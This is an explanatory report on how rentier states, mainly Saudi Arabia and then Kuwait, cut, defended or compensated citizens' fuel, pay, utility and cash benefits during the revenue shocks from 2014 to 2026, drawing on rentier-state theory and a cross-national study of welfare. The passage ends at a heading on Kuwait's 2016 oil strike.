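# What happens to citizen entitlements when rentier governments face fiscal strain

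## What a rentier state is and what it gives its citizens

A rentier state gets all or a large part of its revenue from rents. Rent, in this broad sense, is government income from a resource, a foreign donor or an asset, rather than from taxes on citizens' work or spending. Oil and gas sales, aid, canal tolls and investment fund returns all qualify. Many rentier governments pass part of this money on as cheap fuel, public jobs, free services or cash. These benefits become entitlements when people expect them simply because they are citizens, whether or not a law guarantees them.

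Most rentier governments have at some point had less to hand out than citizens had come to expect, because oil prices fell, donors withdrew or wars closed shipping lanes. The Gulf monarchies, Iran, Nigeria, Jordan, the Palestinian Authority and Alaska have differed a good deal in what they then cut and what their citizens managed to keep. Their experience is also relevant to newer proposals to pay citizens out of income from artificial intelligence, since that money would not come from the recipients' own taxes either.

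### The definition

Early twentieth-century economists used the phrase "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments" (quoted in Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*).

*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987), a chapter in a volume Hazem Beblawi edited with Giacomo Luciani, narrowed the definition by setting four conditions. First, rent must predominate, since every economy contains some rent, and whether it does is a matter of judgment. Second, the rent must come from abroad, because domestic rent needs a productive domestic economy to pay it. Third, only a few people may generate the rent, while the rest distribute or spend it, so a country that lives on tourism does not qualify if most of its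 people work for the income. Fourth, the government must be the main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition closely. Oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenue and at least 95% of their exports, but employed no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force.

Beblawi used the term "semi-rentier" for Arab countries, such as Jordan, Syria and Egypt, that had little oil but lived partly on aid, transit fees and money sent home by workers abroad. This kind of rent depends on what the donor wants. According to Beblawi, Arab oil states gave aid to their neighbours for much the same reason they spent money at home, "to buy allegiance or rather avoid trouble", and they dropped their commitments to Egypt after it made peace with Israel. Alaska, an American state with oil income and a large investment fund, meets the broad test for a rentier state but would not meet Beblawi's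 stricter one.

### Why a government without taxes might owe its citizens less

In an oil-funded rentier state, foreign buyers pay the treasury for oil, so officials do not have to find out what citizens earn or persuade them to hand over a share. Beblawi described the resulting budget as a one-sided document, a list of spending with almost no taxes to match. The argument is that citizens who pay no taxes lack tax leverage, the influence people have because the government needs their taxes. Historians have argued that the demand for representation in early modern England and France arose when sovereigns tried to raise taxes. Ross applies the same logic in reverse and calls it the "taxation effect", meaning that people are less likely to demand an account of government spending when their rulers do not tax them.

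Luciani added that a government funded by taxes has a selfish reason to educate its people and keep them healthy, because its revenue grows when they prosper, while a government funded by oil sales does not. He wrote of the oil-funded state that "all it needs is an expenditure policy", a line that Gray quotes and then disputes in *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*. Rent also pays for patronage that reduces discontent, and for police and soldiers to deal with what remains. The result is an exchange that scholars call the rentier bargain, in which rulers supply benefits and low taxes and citizens accept having little say.

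The historical evidence for this is mixed. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that rulers in Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil, and Laurie Brand's that pressure for representation grew in Jordan when aid and remittances fell in the 1980s. He also cites John Waterbury, who saw little sign that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how rulers used the money. Heavy taxes there had produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but no push for democracy. If Waterbury is right, the absence of taxes cannot explain much about the region's politics, and new taxes need not bring new rights. Researchers have since run experiments on whether paying tax raises people's demands. Ross concluded from his own statistical study of 113 states between 1971 and 1997 that oil and mineral wealth tends to make states less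 democratic, but his conclusion is about regimes and does not settle whether people without tax leverage can protect a fuel subsidy.

Citizens may have other means, such as striking, rioting, joining a rebellion or, where elections matter, voting. Early proponents of the classical theory treated the state as autonomous, free to spend its remaining money as it liked once it had paid society off or repressed it. Gray replied that no ruler has unlimited power to repress, and that even a rich one needs some minimum of public toleration. The classical theory also didn't explain differences within the Gulf, such as why Kuwait has an assertive parliament while Saudi Arabia has almost no democratic institutions. Gray uses the term "late rentierism" for the Gulf since about 1990. Rulers still live on rent and refuse to share real power, but they respond to what society wants, plan further ahead and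 worry about jobs. Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980, and oil income per person never regained its 1970s level, even in the boom of 2003 to 2008. *A Theory of “Late Rentierism” in the Arab States of the Gulf* (Gray, 2011) keeps the older theory's broad claims but faults it for failing to keep up with such changes.

Gulf governments raised energy prices after oil prices fell in 2014 and met little public opposition, though more would be expected if benefits simply bought citizens' consent. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Economic Adjustment and Reform in the Context of a Rentier State* suggests that the social contract is more resilient than the theory implies and covers more than money. Rivlin, in *Will Low Oil Prices Force Change In the GCC?*, proposed that it might also cover order, which Gulf citizens had come to value for its own sake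 as they saw wars in Syria, Iraq, Libya and Yemen on the news every day. (The GCC, or Gulf Cooperation Council, consists of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.) In Qatar, the share of citizens who named order and stability as their top priority rose from 37% in 2011 to 75% in 2014. This explanation is plausible but rests largely on a poll from one very rich country, taken before most of the cuts. Survey experiments in Qatar have since tested more directly which benefits people would give up.

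### What citizens receive

Beblawi traced the sharing of oil wealth in the Gulf to Kuwait in the early 1950s, where Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim had the government buy land from notable families at prices that had little to do with market value. The broader benefits that followed fall into five kinds, which differ in who gains and in how easily people notice when they shrink.

| Benefit | Who receives it | How visible a cut is | How a government can cut it quietly |
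|---|---|---|---|
| Price subsidy: fuel, power, water or food below cost | Everyone who buys, often including foreigners and firms; heavy users gain most | Very visible: the new price is on the pump or the bill | Let a formula move the price in small steps; charge foreigners or heavy users first; let supplies run short |
| Public jobs and pay | Citizens on the payroll, and their families | Very visible for a pay cut, much less so for a vacancy that stays empty | Freeze hiring; hold pay still while prices rise; trim allowances |
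| Free services: schools, clinics, housing | Citizens who use them, sometimes foreigners too | Hard to see at first | Build less; let queues lengthen; add small fees |
| Cash transfers | Every citizen, or only those who meet a test | Very visible if the sum falls or a payment stops | Keep the sum fixed through inflation; tighten the test |
| Freedom from tax | Anyone who would otherwise pay; people with high incomes or high spending gain most | Visible on every receipt if the new tax is on sales | Raise fees and fines; tax companies or foreigners first |

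Beblawi observed that every Gulf citizen without a business or a private job could reasonably hope for a government post, and that most who hoped for one got it. Rivlin calculated that in 2014 the governments of five Gulf states employed over 60% of working citizens, while over 80% of foreign workers were in the private sector. A cut in public pay therefore affects most citizen households and spares most foreigners, whereas a rise in the petrol price affects both groups. Governments can also place the burden on foreigners. After 2014, Kuwait decided to raise electricity and water charges for foreign residents, who have no vote and can lose their right to stay.

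A hiring freeze hurts young citizens who never get the government jobs their parents had. No one is individually told of a loss, and those who lose out are not yet in an office or union where they could organise. Inflation similarly erodes a fixed cash payment without the government having to announce a cut, so the nominal size of a benefit is a poor guide to whether it has kept its value.

Benefits often grow just before they become hard to afford. Oil was expensive in 2011, three years before its price collapsed. When protests spread through the Arab world that year, Gulf rulers responded by spending more on their citizens. Saudi Arabia allocated more than $100 billion to new welfare measures in 2011 and 2012, Rivlin reports. Qatar, which had seen no protests, raised the pay of citizens in public jobs by 60%, and by 120% in the police and the military.

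### Welfare or neglect

Not all political scientists expect rulers with oil to be this generous. Rentier state theorists expect co-optation, in which rulers use welfare to win acceptance. Others, many of whom build formal models of how elites behave, expect rulers to neglect health and schooling. They reason that these services help an economy grow and so raise tax revenue, but rulers who live on oil gain little from that, and an educated population is better able to challenge them.

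Statistical studies have not settled whether resource rents lead states to provide more for their citizens. Morrison, in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, grouped all non-tax revenue together, including foreign aid, and found that it was associated with higher social spending in dictatorships and lower taxes on elites in democracies. Most other studies have found that resource rents are associated with worse health and education. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point to a flaw in many of these studies. Oil inflates a country's national income, so comparing it with countries that have the same income but no oil means comparing it with places that had developed much further, which makes its schools and clinics look bad.

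Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around President Teodoro Obiang kept the rents, they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

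Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to rulers' fear of being overthrown. They argue that rulers with oil will enrich themselves and provide little welfare unless an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government. Rulers then provide more, because they may lose everything and because better schools and clinics can draw away the movement's supporters. Brief riots and separatist revolts do not have this effect. Separatists want their own state, so they are hard to win over with national welfare services, and governments usually treat them as a military problem. Rulers without oil may face the same threat from a mass movement, but they have to choose between soldiers and clinics, while rulers with oil can pay for both.

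#### Oman before and after 1970

The idea came from British diplomatic archives on Oman. When oil was discovered there in the mid-1960s, Oman had almost no infrastructure and few people could read. Sultan Said, who was deeply averse to debt, refused to spend the new income on infrastructure or education. The 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Said held the view of schooling that the formal models attribute to such rulers, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

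A revolt had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. In 1968 its leaders adopted an openly Marxist programme and set out to liberate the whole country, and by 1970 a second movement was organising attacks in the cities of the north. In July of that year Said's son Qaboos, with British backing, deposed him. Some of the new sultan's first decisions were about schools, health facilities and water supply. Total spending more than doubled, to 46 million rials in 1971, and grew by another 70% in 1972, when over 40% of it went on development. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the military, with defence and security still taking 45% of a far larger budget in 1975. By 1976 the army had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

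The archives are good evidence of motive. Qaboos told a British official privately that the sultanate's stability depended on rapid development, and diplomats who had complained freely about his father had no reason to flatter him. But Oman got a new ruler, a serious threat and a surge in oil income within a few years of one another, and British advisers strongly influenced policy throughout, so the effects of these causes can't be separated by studying Oman alone. Eibl and Hertog found that welfare also followed unrest in the other Arabian monarchies, including some that had neither a colonial power nor a palace coup, though all of them faced the same wave of Arab nationalism.

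#### The statistical tests

Eibl and Hertog therefore studied countries around the world. They measured threat with V-Dem, a large dataset of expert ratings, and counted a country as threatened from the first year experts saw a movement that posed a substantial danger to the regime. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents. The outcomes were equality of access to health care and to education, and enrolment in primary and secondary school.

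The main method, generalised synthetic control, estimates what would have happened in a threatened country without the threat. The model is

Y_it = δ_it T_it + x′_it β + λ′_i f_t + ε_it

Y is the outcome, such as secondary enrolment, in country i and year t. T is 0 before the threat appears and 1 afterwards, and δ is the effect of the threat. x′β covers influences the researchers can measure, such as urbanisation. The factors f are unmeasured influences that change over time and affect many countries, λ is each country's sensitivity to them, and ε is the remainder. The procedure estimates f from countries that never faced the threat, then finds the λ that best fits the threatened country's record in the years before it. Together these give a projected path for the later years, and the estimated effect is the gap between the actual and projected paths.

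Over the 15 years after a threat to the central government, secondary enrolment in oil-rich countries was 15 percentage points higher than would be expected from the comparison. Access to health care and education also became more equal. Results for primary enrolment were mixed, perhaps because even poor countries have nearly full primary enrolment, which leaves little room for a difference. There was no consistent improvement in oil-rich countries that faced separatists, or in countries without oil that faced either kind of threat.

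A second method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in threatened countries with the change in others over the same period. It also allowed Eibl and Hertog to test how the effect of a threat varied with the level of oil rents. The effect on secondary enrolment and on both measures of equality was positive only where oil rents were high, though the result for equality in education did not hold in every version of the model.

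The study has considerable limits, most of which Eibl and Hertog acknowledge. Threats do not occur at random, and bad public services may help cause them. They respond that threatened and comparison countries were on similar paths beforehand, and that a decline in services before the threat would make a later improvement harder to detect. Some groups are very small, and one model includes only four threatened countries. The effect appears for left-wing movements, the most common type, but not for religious or far-right movements, which are few. It also disappears when mineral rents or aid are used in place of oil. Those sums are much smaller, so an effect is hard to find, but the study therefore offers little guidance on Jordan or the Palestinian Authority. The design also could not test whether unthreatened oil rulers actually provide less than rulers without oil.

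Eibl and Hertog measured health and education because the records are good. They did not test fuel prices, public-sector pay or cash payments, the benefits that governments under strain have most often fought over with their citizens. For understanding what happens to benefits in hard times, this choice of outcomes matters more than the points above.

The study also explains how welfare begins, not whether it survives a loss of revenue, though Eibl and Hertog suggest that it might. Welfare systems are "sticky", they write, because people organise their lives around them and because a cut gives opponents something to rally against. Oman's government went on providing generous services even after the country's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s. Yet their theory could also support the opposite forecast. If rulers pay for welfare because they are afraid, they should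 pay less once the danger has passed and money is short. Choosing between the two forecasts requires cases in which revenue fell.

### Four revenue shocks

When oil prices collapsed in 1986, Gulf governments adjusted mainly by spending less, but left subsidies largely in place. The price fall that began in 2014 affected household budgets more. Rivlin reports that Gulf oil export revenue dropped by about half between 2012 and 2015, although production rose by almost 5%. Governments cut construction first, then raised fuel and utility prices, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced a value-added tax in 2018. In 2020 the pandemic stopped much of the world's travel, which reduced demand for oil. The 2026 shock came from the war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. Unlike a fall in price, which hurts every exporter, a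 closed strait hurts the countries behind it and can enrich producers elsewhere by raising the price of their oil.

After the same shock, some governments can also delay cuts much longer than others. Kuwait, for example, had a sovereign wealth fund of around $600 billion in 2016 and could borrow cheaply. Savings, credit and outside support form a fiscal buffer, which makes citizens' bargaining power harder to judge. If a benefit lasted because the government could still afford it, that is little evidence that its recipients had the power to defend it.

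With that caution, the same questions apply to each country: what the government cut, who resisted and how, what the government gave back, and what remained five years later. A benefit counts as durable if it kept most of its coverage and most of its real value, meaning what it can buy after inflation, for at least five years after the shock. A monthly payment can fail this test even if it always arrives, because inflation can erode its value. When a subsidy ends, households can keep much of its value if the government pays them a compensating transfer, which is cash to make up for the higher price. For the 2026 cuts, the first three questions have partial answers, but the last can't be answered until 2031.

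## Saudi Arabia: pay cuts reversed, subsidies replaced by a cash transfer

When oil prices fell in 2014, the Saudi government drew on its savings for about eighteen months before charging citizens more. Its 2015 deficit was 367 billion riyals ($98 billion), or about 15% of GDP. Saudis paid no income tax and had no elected parliament, legal parties or independent trade unions through which to bargain. The king appoints the Shura Council, a consultative assembly that cannot block his decrees. Yet by the end of 2017 the government had reversed its largest cut to citizens' pay and started a cash benefit that reached about half of all citizens.

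### Price rises and the water bills of 2016

On 28 December 2015 the government announced that fuel prices would rise the next day. Ordinary petrol went from 0.45 to 0.75 riyals a litre and premium from 0.60 to 0.90, which was still only about 24 US cents. Electricity became dearer only for households that used more than 4,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. Everyone else went on paying 5 halalas per kWh for the first 2,000 and 10 for the next 2,000. (A halala is a hundredth of a riyal.)

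Higher water prices caused far more anger. Households had paid about 10 halalas per cubic metre for the first 50 cubic metres a month. The new tariff kept a similar price for only the first 15 cubic metres, rose steeply after that, and added a sewerage charge. The monthly bill for a large family using 45 cubic metres rose from roughly 5 riyals to roughly 90. That was not much money for most families, but the increase was hard to miss, and people posted their bills on social media. The water minister, Abdullah al-Husayen, added to the anger by suggesting that people who complained could dig their own wells.

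Mohammed bin Salman, the king's son, was then deputy crown prince and in charge of economic policy. In April 2016 he told an interviewer that the ministry had carried out the change badly, and King Salman dismissed al-Husayen over the complaints the same month. The government kept the higher tariff and gave no refunds.

### The pay cuts of September 2016

Public pay took up about 45% of government spending in 2015, and around two-thirds of working Saudis were on the state payroll. On 26 September 2016 the king cut ministers' salaries by 20% and the housing and furnishing allowances of Shura Council members by 15%. The cabinet cancelled, suspended or reduced many of public employees' allowances on top of basic pay, and withheld the annual pay rise. Soldiers fighting on the border with Yemen were exempt. The cuts to employees' allowances mattered far more to the budget and to households than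 the cut to ministers' salaries, because allowances could make up as much as a third of an employee's take-home pay.

Officials defended the cuts clumsily on a television programme that October. The civil service minister, Khaled al-Araj, said that public employees did about an hour of real work a day. The deputy economy minister, Mohammed al-Tuwaijri, said that the country would have gone bankrupt within a few years without reform.

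On 22 April 2017, less than seven months after the cuts, the king restored the allowances of civil servants and military personnel. He also gave two months' extra salary to soldiers serving in the Yemen war and dismissed al-Araj. On 21 June he ordered back pay for the months in which employees had gone without their allowances.

### Why the king gave the allowances back

Al-Tuwaijri attributed the reversal to better budget figures. The deficit in the first quarter of 2017 was 26 billion riyals, about half what the government had planned for. But a single quarter is a poor basis for a lasting pay decision, and much of the improvement came from the rise in oil prices after exporters agreed in November 2016 to limit production. The deficit for all of 2017 was about 230 billion riyals, well above the budgeted 198 billion. The first-quarter figures may have made the reversal look affordable, but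 they do not explain why the government chose to spend the money on restoring pay.

Anonymous social media accounts had called for protests in four cities that April. The timing suggests that these calls could have prompted the reversal of the pay cuts, and the dismissal of a minister who had insulted public employees suggests that the rulers were watching those employees' mood. However, few people, if any, seem to have turned out. Demonstrations are illegal in Saudi Arabia and the police had prepared for these, so the rulers could have stopped them by force and had less need to prevent them by restoring pay. The people calling for protests also had other grievances, and the government never acknowledged a connection.

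There was also an economic case for reversing the pay cuts. The non-oil economy had grown by only about 0.2% in 2016, and in January 2017 consumer prices were lower than a year earlier for the first time in more than a decade. Families who lived on public salaries were the main customers of many private firms, which the government was counting on to create jobs. Concern about demand would also explain why the government decided around the same time to delay the next rise in energy prices from mid-2017 to 2018.

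The succession may also help explain the reversal. The April decree credited Mohammed bin Salman with recommending the restoration. On 21 June, the day of the order for back pay, the king made him crown prince in place of his older cousin Mohammed bin Nayef, who as interior minister had long commanded the internal security forces. A prince about to displace such a rival would plausibly want the support of soldiers, police and civil servants. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and weak demand could also justify giving people more money. But the succession explains why the decree publicly credited the prince and why the back pay was ordered that day, while the budget figures explain neither.

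None of these accounts involves leverage from paying taxes. If public employees had any bargaining power, it came from their numbers, their spending and the weapons some of them carried. It may also have depended on a contest within the royal family that ended in June 2017.

### The Citizen's Account

The government still planned to raise energy prices, but it first set up a cash transfer to compensate citizens. It announced the Citizen's Account in December 2016, opened registration in February 2017 and made the first payment on 21 December 2017, eleven days before the next round of price rises. That payment totaled about 2 billion riyals and covered more than 10 million people. Families had received no such compensation when their water bills rose in 2016.

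Applicants must be Saudi citizens living in the kingdom, with some exceptions for foreign spouses and children of citizens. Each household registers online and declares its members and its income from all sources, which officials check against government records. The payment depends on the size and ages of the household and on its income. At the rates in use in the mid-2020s, the full monthly amount in riyals was

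P = 720 + 360a + 216c

where a is the number of dependants aged 18 or over and c the number of younger ones. A couple with three young children could therefore receive up to 720 + 360 + 3 × 216 = 1,728 riyals. The payment shrinks as income rises and stops at a ceiling, which is higher for larger families. Iran had replaced cheap fuel with cash for nearly everyone in 2010, but the Saudi government left out the better-off.

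The Citizen's Account pays a family the same amount however much power or petrol it uses. A family that uses less keeps the money it saves, so the transfer protects its income while the higher price still discourages waste. Unlike cheap fuel, the transfer reaches only applicants whom officials approve.

The cash transfer has held its value better than many cash benefits. The average payment per family rose from a little over 900 riyals in the first month to nearly 1,500 in 2025, while consumer prices rose by about a sixth. Much of the increase in payments came from a supplement that the king ordered in July 2022, when global inflation was high. The averages are only a rough guide because they also change when families enter or leave the programme. By 2025 the programme was paying about 3 billion riyals a month to around 10 million people.

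### A new tax and a new allowance, 2018

On 1 January 2018 Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax (VAT) on most sales. On the same day the price of premium petrol rose from 0.90 to 2.04 riyals a litre, and ordinary petrol from 0.75 to 1.37. Households now paid 0.18 riyals per kWh for the first 6,000 kWh of electricity they used each month, more than three times what they had previously paid for the first 2,000 kWh.

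Within a week, after many complaints online, the king ordered a cost-of-living allowance. For one year, civil servants and soldiers would receive an extra 1,000 riyals a month, and pensioners and people on social insurance would receive 500. The state would also pay the VAT on private schooling, private health care and part of the price of a first home. An official put the cost at more than 50 billion riyals. VAT brought in about 46 billion in its first year, so the government gave back roughly as much as the new tax raised. Foreign residents and Saudis in private firms paid the tax, but the largest allowance went to people on the state payroll, who had regained their old allowances nine months earlier.

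The king later renewed the allowance, and public employees came to count on it.

### The cuts of 2020

The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark for oil, fell below $20 a barrel in April 2020, during the pandemic. On 11 May the finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, announced that the cost-of-living allowance would end on 1 June and that VAT would rise from 5% to 15% on 1 July. Together with cuts to other spending, these measures were worth about 100 billion riyals. Annual inflation rose from 0.5% in June to 6.1% in July.

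For public employees this was a large loss. Tripling the tax rate raises the price of a taxed item by up to about 9.5% (1.15/1.05 − 1). An employee who had earned 10,000 riyals a month, including the allowance, now earned 9,000. If the employee spent all of it on taxed goods and shops passed on the full tax, the 9,000 riyals would buy what about 8,200 had bought before, so purchasing power would fall by nearly 18%. Actual losses were smaller, because rent and some other items are exempt.

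The government did not reverse the 15% VAT rate this time. In 2021 the crown prince described the rate as temporary and said it would last between one and five years. It was still in force in October 2026, when the electricity company used it in a sample bill. The government made two narrower concessions. In October 2020 it replaced the VAT on property sales with a 5% tax, and in July 2021 the king capped petrol prices at their June level, with the state paying any difference.

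### Why the 2020 cuts held

The obvious emergency in 2020 and the lockdowns that kept people off the streets help explain why the government could impose the cuts, but not why the cuts lasted. In 2022 high oil prices produced a budget surplus of about 104 billion riyals, yet the government restored neither the allowance nor the old tax rate. In 2017 it had restored the earlier allowances while running a large deficit, so lack of money cannot be the main difference between the two episodes.

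The allowances that the cabinet cut in 2016 were a long-standing part of public pay that families had planned around, whereas the cost-of-living allowance was two and a half years old and the king had introduced it for a single year. Ending it returned pay to its 2017 level. The rest of the burden fell on everyone who shopped, including millions of foreigners with no political standing, and shoppers are harder to organise than employees who share an office or a barracks. Poorer citizens also still had the Citizen's Account, which did not exist in 2016.

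Politics had changed as well. In 2017, after Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince, the authorities arrested prominent clerics and activists and held hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. By 2020 he had no serious rival, and complaining in public had become much more dangerous, so he had less need for the goodwill of public employees than he may have had in the spring of 2017.

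With only one case on each side and many differences between them, it is impossible to say how much each of these factors mattered. The type of benefit and the crown prince's stronger position are both more convincing explanations than the state of the budget. The longer-run pattern is clearer, because five years after the 2014 shock public employees still had their old allowances, while cheap energy and freedom from sales tax were gone.

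### The tariffs and payments of October 2026

Saudi Arabia did not lose revenue overall in 2026, despite the regional war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Oil production averaged 7.9 million barrels a day in the first nine months, down from 9.3 million a year earlier, but the price averaged $88.7 a barrel. According to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026), the government expected revenue of 1,191 billion riyals, 3.7% more than budgeted. The strain came from spending, which the government expected to reach 1,436 billion riyals instead of the approved 1,313 billion. The extra money went on food stockpiles, support for public service companies and military plans that had been brought forward. The expected deficit grew from 165 billion to 245 billion riyals, or 4.9% of GDP.

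On 25 October the state electricity and water companies announced higher tariffs from 1 January 2027. Electricity prices will rise by 5% to 17%, and most customers' water bills will double or triple. Monica Malik, chief economist at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, called these the most significant changes to utility subsidies since 2018 (Stenlund, 2026, *Saudiarabien höjer elpriserna rejält*).

Small users' electricity bills will rise by a larger percentage than the price per kWh. Residential customers will pay 21 halalas per kWh up to 6,000 kWh a month and 33 above that. MEED's *Saudi Arabia raises electricity tariffs* (2026) gives the largest residential increase as 16.7%, which matches a move from 18 to 21. But Al Watan's *تعرّف على تفاصيل التعريفة الجديدة لخدمة الكهرباء بالمملكة* (2026) also lists a new fixed charge of 70 to 100 riyals a month, which depends on the capacity of the household's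 circuit breaker and replaces a smaller meter fee. Akhbaar24's *آلية احتساب فاتورة الكهرباء في القطاع السكني* reproduces the electricity company's example of a 322-riyal bill for 1,000 kWh, with 210 for power, 70 for the fixed charge and 42 in VAT. At the old rate of 18 halalas, with a meter fee of around 10 riyals, the same household would have paid about 219 including VAT, so its bill rises by nearly half.

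The king ordered compensation on the day of the announcement, again on the crown prince's proposal. Arab News' *King Salman orders measures to support citizens following Crown Prince’s proposal* (2026) lists the groups that will receive 500 riyals a month: civilian and military employees, retirees, eligible relatives of deceased social insurance beneficiaries, and people on social security. This is half what public employees received in 2018.

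The order also raised the wage a Saudi must earn to count towards the quota of citizens that private firms have to employ, a policy known as Saudization. The wage will go from 4,000 to 5,000 riyals a month in mid-2027 and to 6,000 in mid-2028. Mostafa (2026), in *Saudi Arabia announces support measures as electricity and water tariffs rise*, and others described this as a higher minimum wage for Saudis in private firms, though strictly it only determines who counts towards the quota. A firm that needs the worker for its quota has a strong reason to pay it, but a firm that has met its quota has less. The cost falls on employers, who will also be paying more for power and water.

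### One household's bill

The published rates allow a rough comparison for a single family. Suppose it has six members who each use 250 litres of water a day, or 45 cubic metres a month in total, and that it uses 2,000 kWh of electricity on a small connection. The water and sewerage rates come from الاقتصادية's *21 هللة للكهرباء السكنية وريال للمياه في السعودية من أول يناير* (2026). For the two services together, a household pays 1.5 riyals per cubic metre for the first 15, 3 for the next 15 and 6 for the 15 after that, plus a fixed 30 riyals for a small meter. With 15% VAT on everything:

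- electricity: 1.15 × (2,000 × 0.21 + 70) = 563.5 riyals
- water and sewerage: 1.15 × (22.5 + 45 + 90 + 30) = 215.6 riyals

The old electricity bill in the table is calculated from the 18-halala rate and a 10-riyal meter fee. The old water bill is Stenlund's range, and the new water bill is assumed to be two to three times as high.

| Riyals a month | Before | From January 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
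| Electricity, 2,000 kWh | 426 | 564 | 138 |
| Water and sewerage, 45 cubic metres | 72 to 108 | 216 | 108 to 144 |
| Total | 497 to 533 | 779 | 246 to 282 |
| One support payment | | | 500 |
| Left over | | | 218 to 254 |

A family with one public employee or pensioner therefore gains more than 200 riyals a month, before any effect on other prices. Even if the family used 6,000 kWh in a hot month, the increase would be at most about 420 riyals, which the payment would still cover. A family with two public employees could receive two payments while having only one set of bills.

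A family that depends on a private-sector salary of 8,000 riyals gets no support payment through that job, and the new wage threshold is too low to help it. It would be up to 282 riyals a month worse off unless it qualifies for the Citizen's Account. Foreign residents pay the new tariffs without compensation.

The government will evidently pay many households more than it collects from them in higher tariffs. Any saving in the first years has to come from foreigners, businesses and Saudis outside the groups that receive support. The saving may grow later if the payment stays at 500 riyals, because steady inflation of 2% would reduce its value by about a tenth in five years. Malik expects the new tariffs to add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to inflation over twelve months. The government can also save more by raising tariffs again.

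The public reaction is hard to judge. *Saudi citizens welcome new financial support measures* (Alhamawi, 2026) reported approval the next day, but people in Saudi Arabia can go to prison for criticising the government online, so published approval is weak evidence of what they think. The government clearly expected objections, since it announced the compensation with the price rise, more than two months before the first new bill. In January 2018, by contrast, the order for an allowance came after the complaints.

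### The 2027 budget and the yearly renewal

In its 2027 budget, the government plans to spend 1,392 billion riyals, 3.1% less than the 2026 estimate, and to run a deficit of 191 billion, or 3.6% of GDP. According to MEED, debt service costs will rise by 31%, offset by lower utility subsidies. The government had little debt in 2016. Borrowing since then let it delay cuts, but the interest now leaves less money for benefits.

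Military spending rises by 3% to 263 billion riyals. Education spending falls by 5% to 195 billion, and health and social development spending falls by 16%, from an estimated 304 billion to 256 billion. This 48 billion riyal reduction is almost as large as the cost of the 2018 allowances, though some of it may reflect one-off spending in 2026. It could also mean fewer clinics or longer waits, and no royal order has offered citizens cash in return.

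On 25 November 2026 the king extended the Citizen's Account and its supplement to the end of 2027 and kept registration open, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *King Salman Orders One-Year Extension of Citizen Account Program* (2026) reports. He had extended the supplement for a few months at a time at first, and later for a year. He has always renewed the payments so far, but recipients have no assurance beyond the current extension, and each renewal appears as a new decision by the king in their favour. The government could stop paying without repealing anything. Public employees had also grown used to the king renewing their cost-of-living allowance, but in May 2020 they got three weeks' notice that it was ending.

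## Kuwait: benefits defended by an elected parliament, and after its suspension

Unlike Saudi Arabia, Kuwait had a parliament that could reject the ruler's decrees, until the emir suspended it in May 2024. Citizens had elected this National Assembly since 1963, with two long interruptions. Kuwait therefore allows a comparison, within one country, of benefits with and without elected representatives to defend them.

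### What Kuwaitis receive

Around 1.5 million of Kuwait's nearly five million residents are citizens. Their benefits include free health care and schooling, subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025). About four in five working Kuwaitis have public jobs, and the state tops up the wages of many who work for private firms. Citizens' houses get electricity at 2 fils (less than one US cent) per kWh, a price set in 1966. Housing support is generous but slow, and around 100,000 families were waiting for a home or a plot in the mid-2020s.

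Kuwait's government spent 19.2 billion dinars ($62 billion) on public-sector pay and subsidies in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, or 81.5% of all its spending, according to the finance ministry. Subsidies were 4.2 billion of this, and pay was 15 billion, more than the government's oil revenue of 13.6 billion. The total comes to about 12,400 dinars ($40,000) per citizen, although some of it went to foreigners, who also use cheap power and hold some public jobs. Capital spending was only 1.7 billion, so Kuwait could not save large sums by postponing construction, as other Gulf governments did after 2014.

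### What the assembly could refuse

The emir, not the assembly, chose the prime minister. Under the 1962 constitution, up to sixteen ministers also sat in the assembly alongside its fifty elected members. If everyone attended, a full cabinet needed only about seventeen other votes to pass a bill. Elected members could therefore stop the government only when most of them agreed.

When assembly members agreed, they had considerable power. No bill could become law without the assembly's approval, and Articles 134 and 136 of the constitution required a law for any general tax or public loan. A single member could summon a minister for public questioning, which could lead to a vote of no confidence. If the assembly declared that it was unable to work with the prime minister, the emir had to either appoint a new cabinet or dissolve the assembly under Article 102, and dissolution meant an election.

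The constitution protected few benefits. It made education a right, but on jobs it required only that the state "endeavor" to make work available. Cheap fuel, power and food depended on ordinary laws and cabinet decisions. Kuwaitis paid no income tax, so they had little of the leverage that taxpayers usually have, but their representatives could stop the government from introducing one.

By early 2016 every other Gulf monarchy had raised fuel prices, while Kuwait's were still "under discussion", as the political economist Karen Young noted in *Economic Reform Barometer*. The Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder attributed the delay to the risk of opposition in parliament. Qatar, which was also very rich but had no elected parliament, had already raised petrol prices by 30% and increased household power and water prices, which makes Kuwait's savings a less likely explanation for the delay.

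### The oil workers' strike, April 2016

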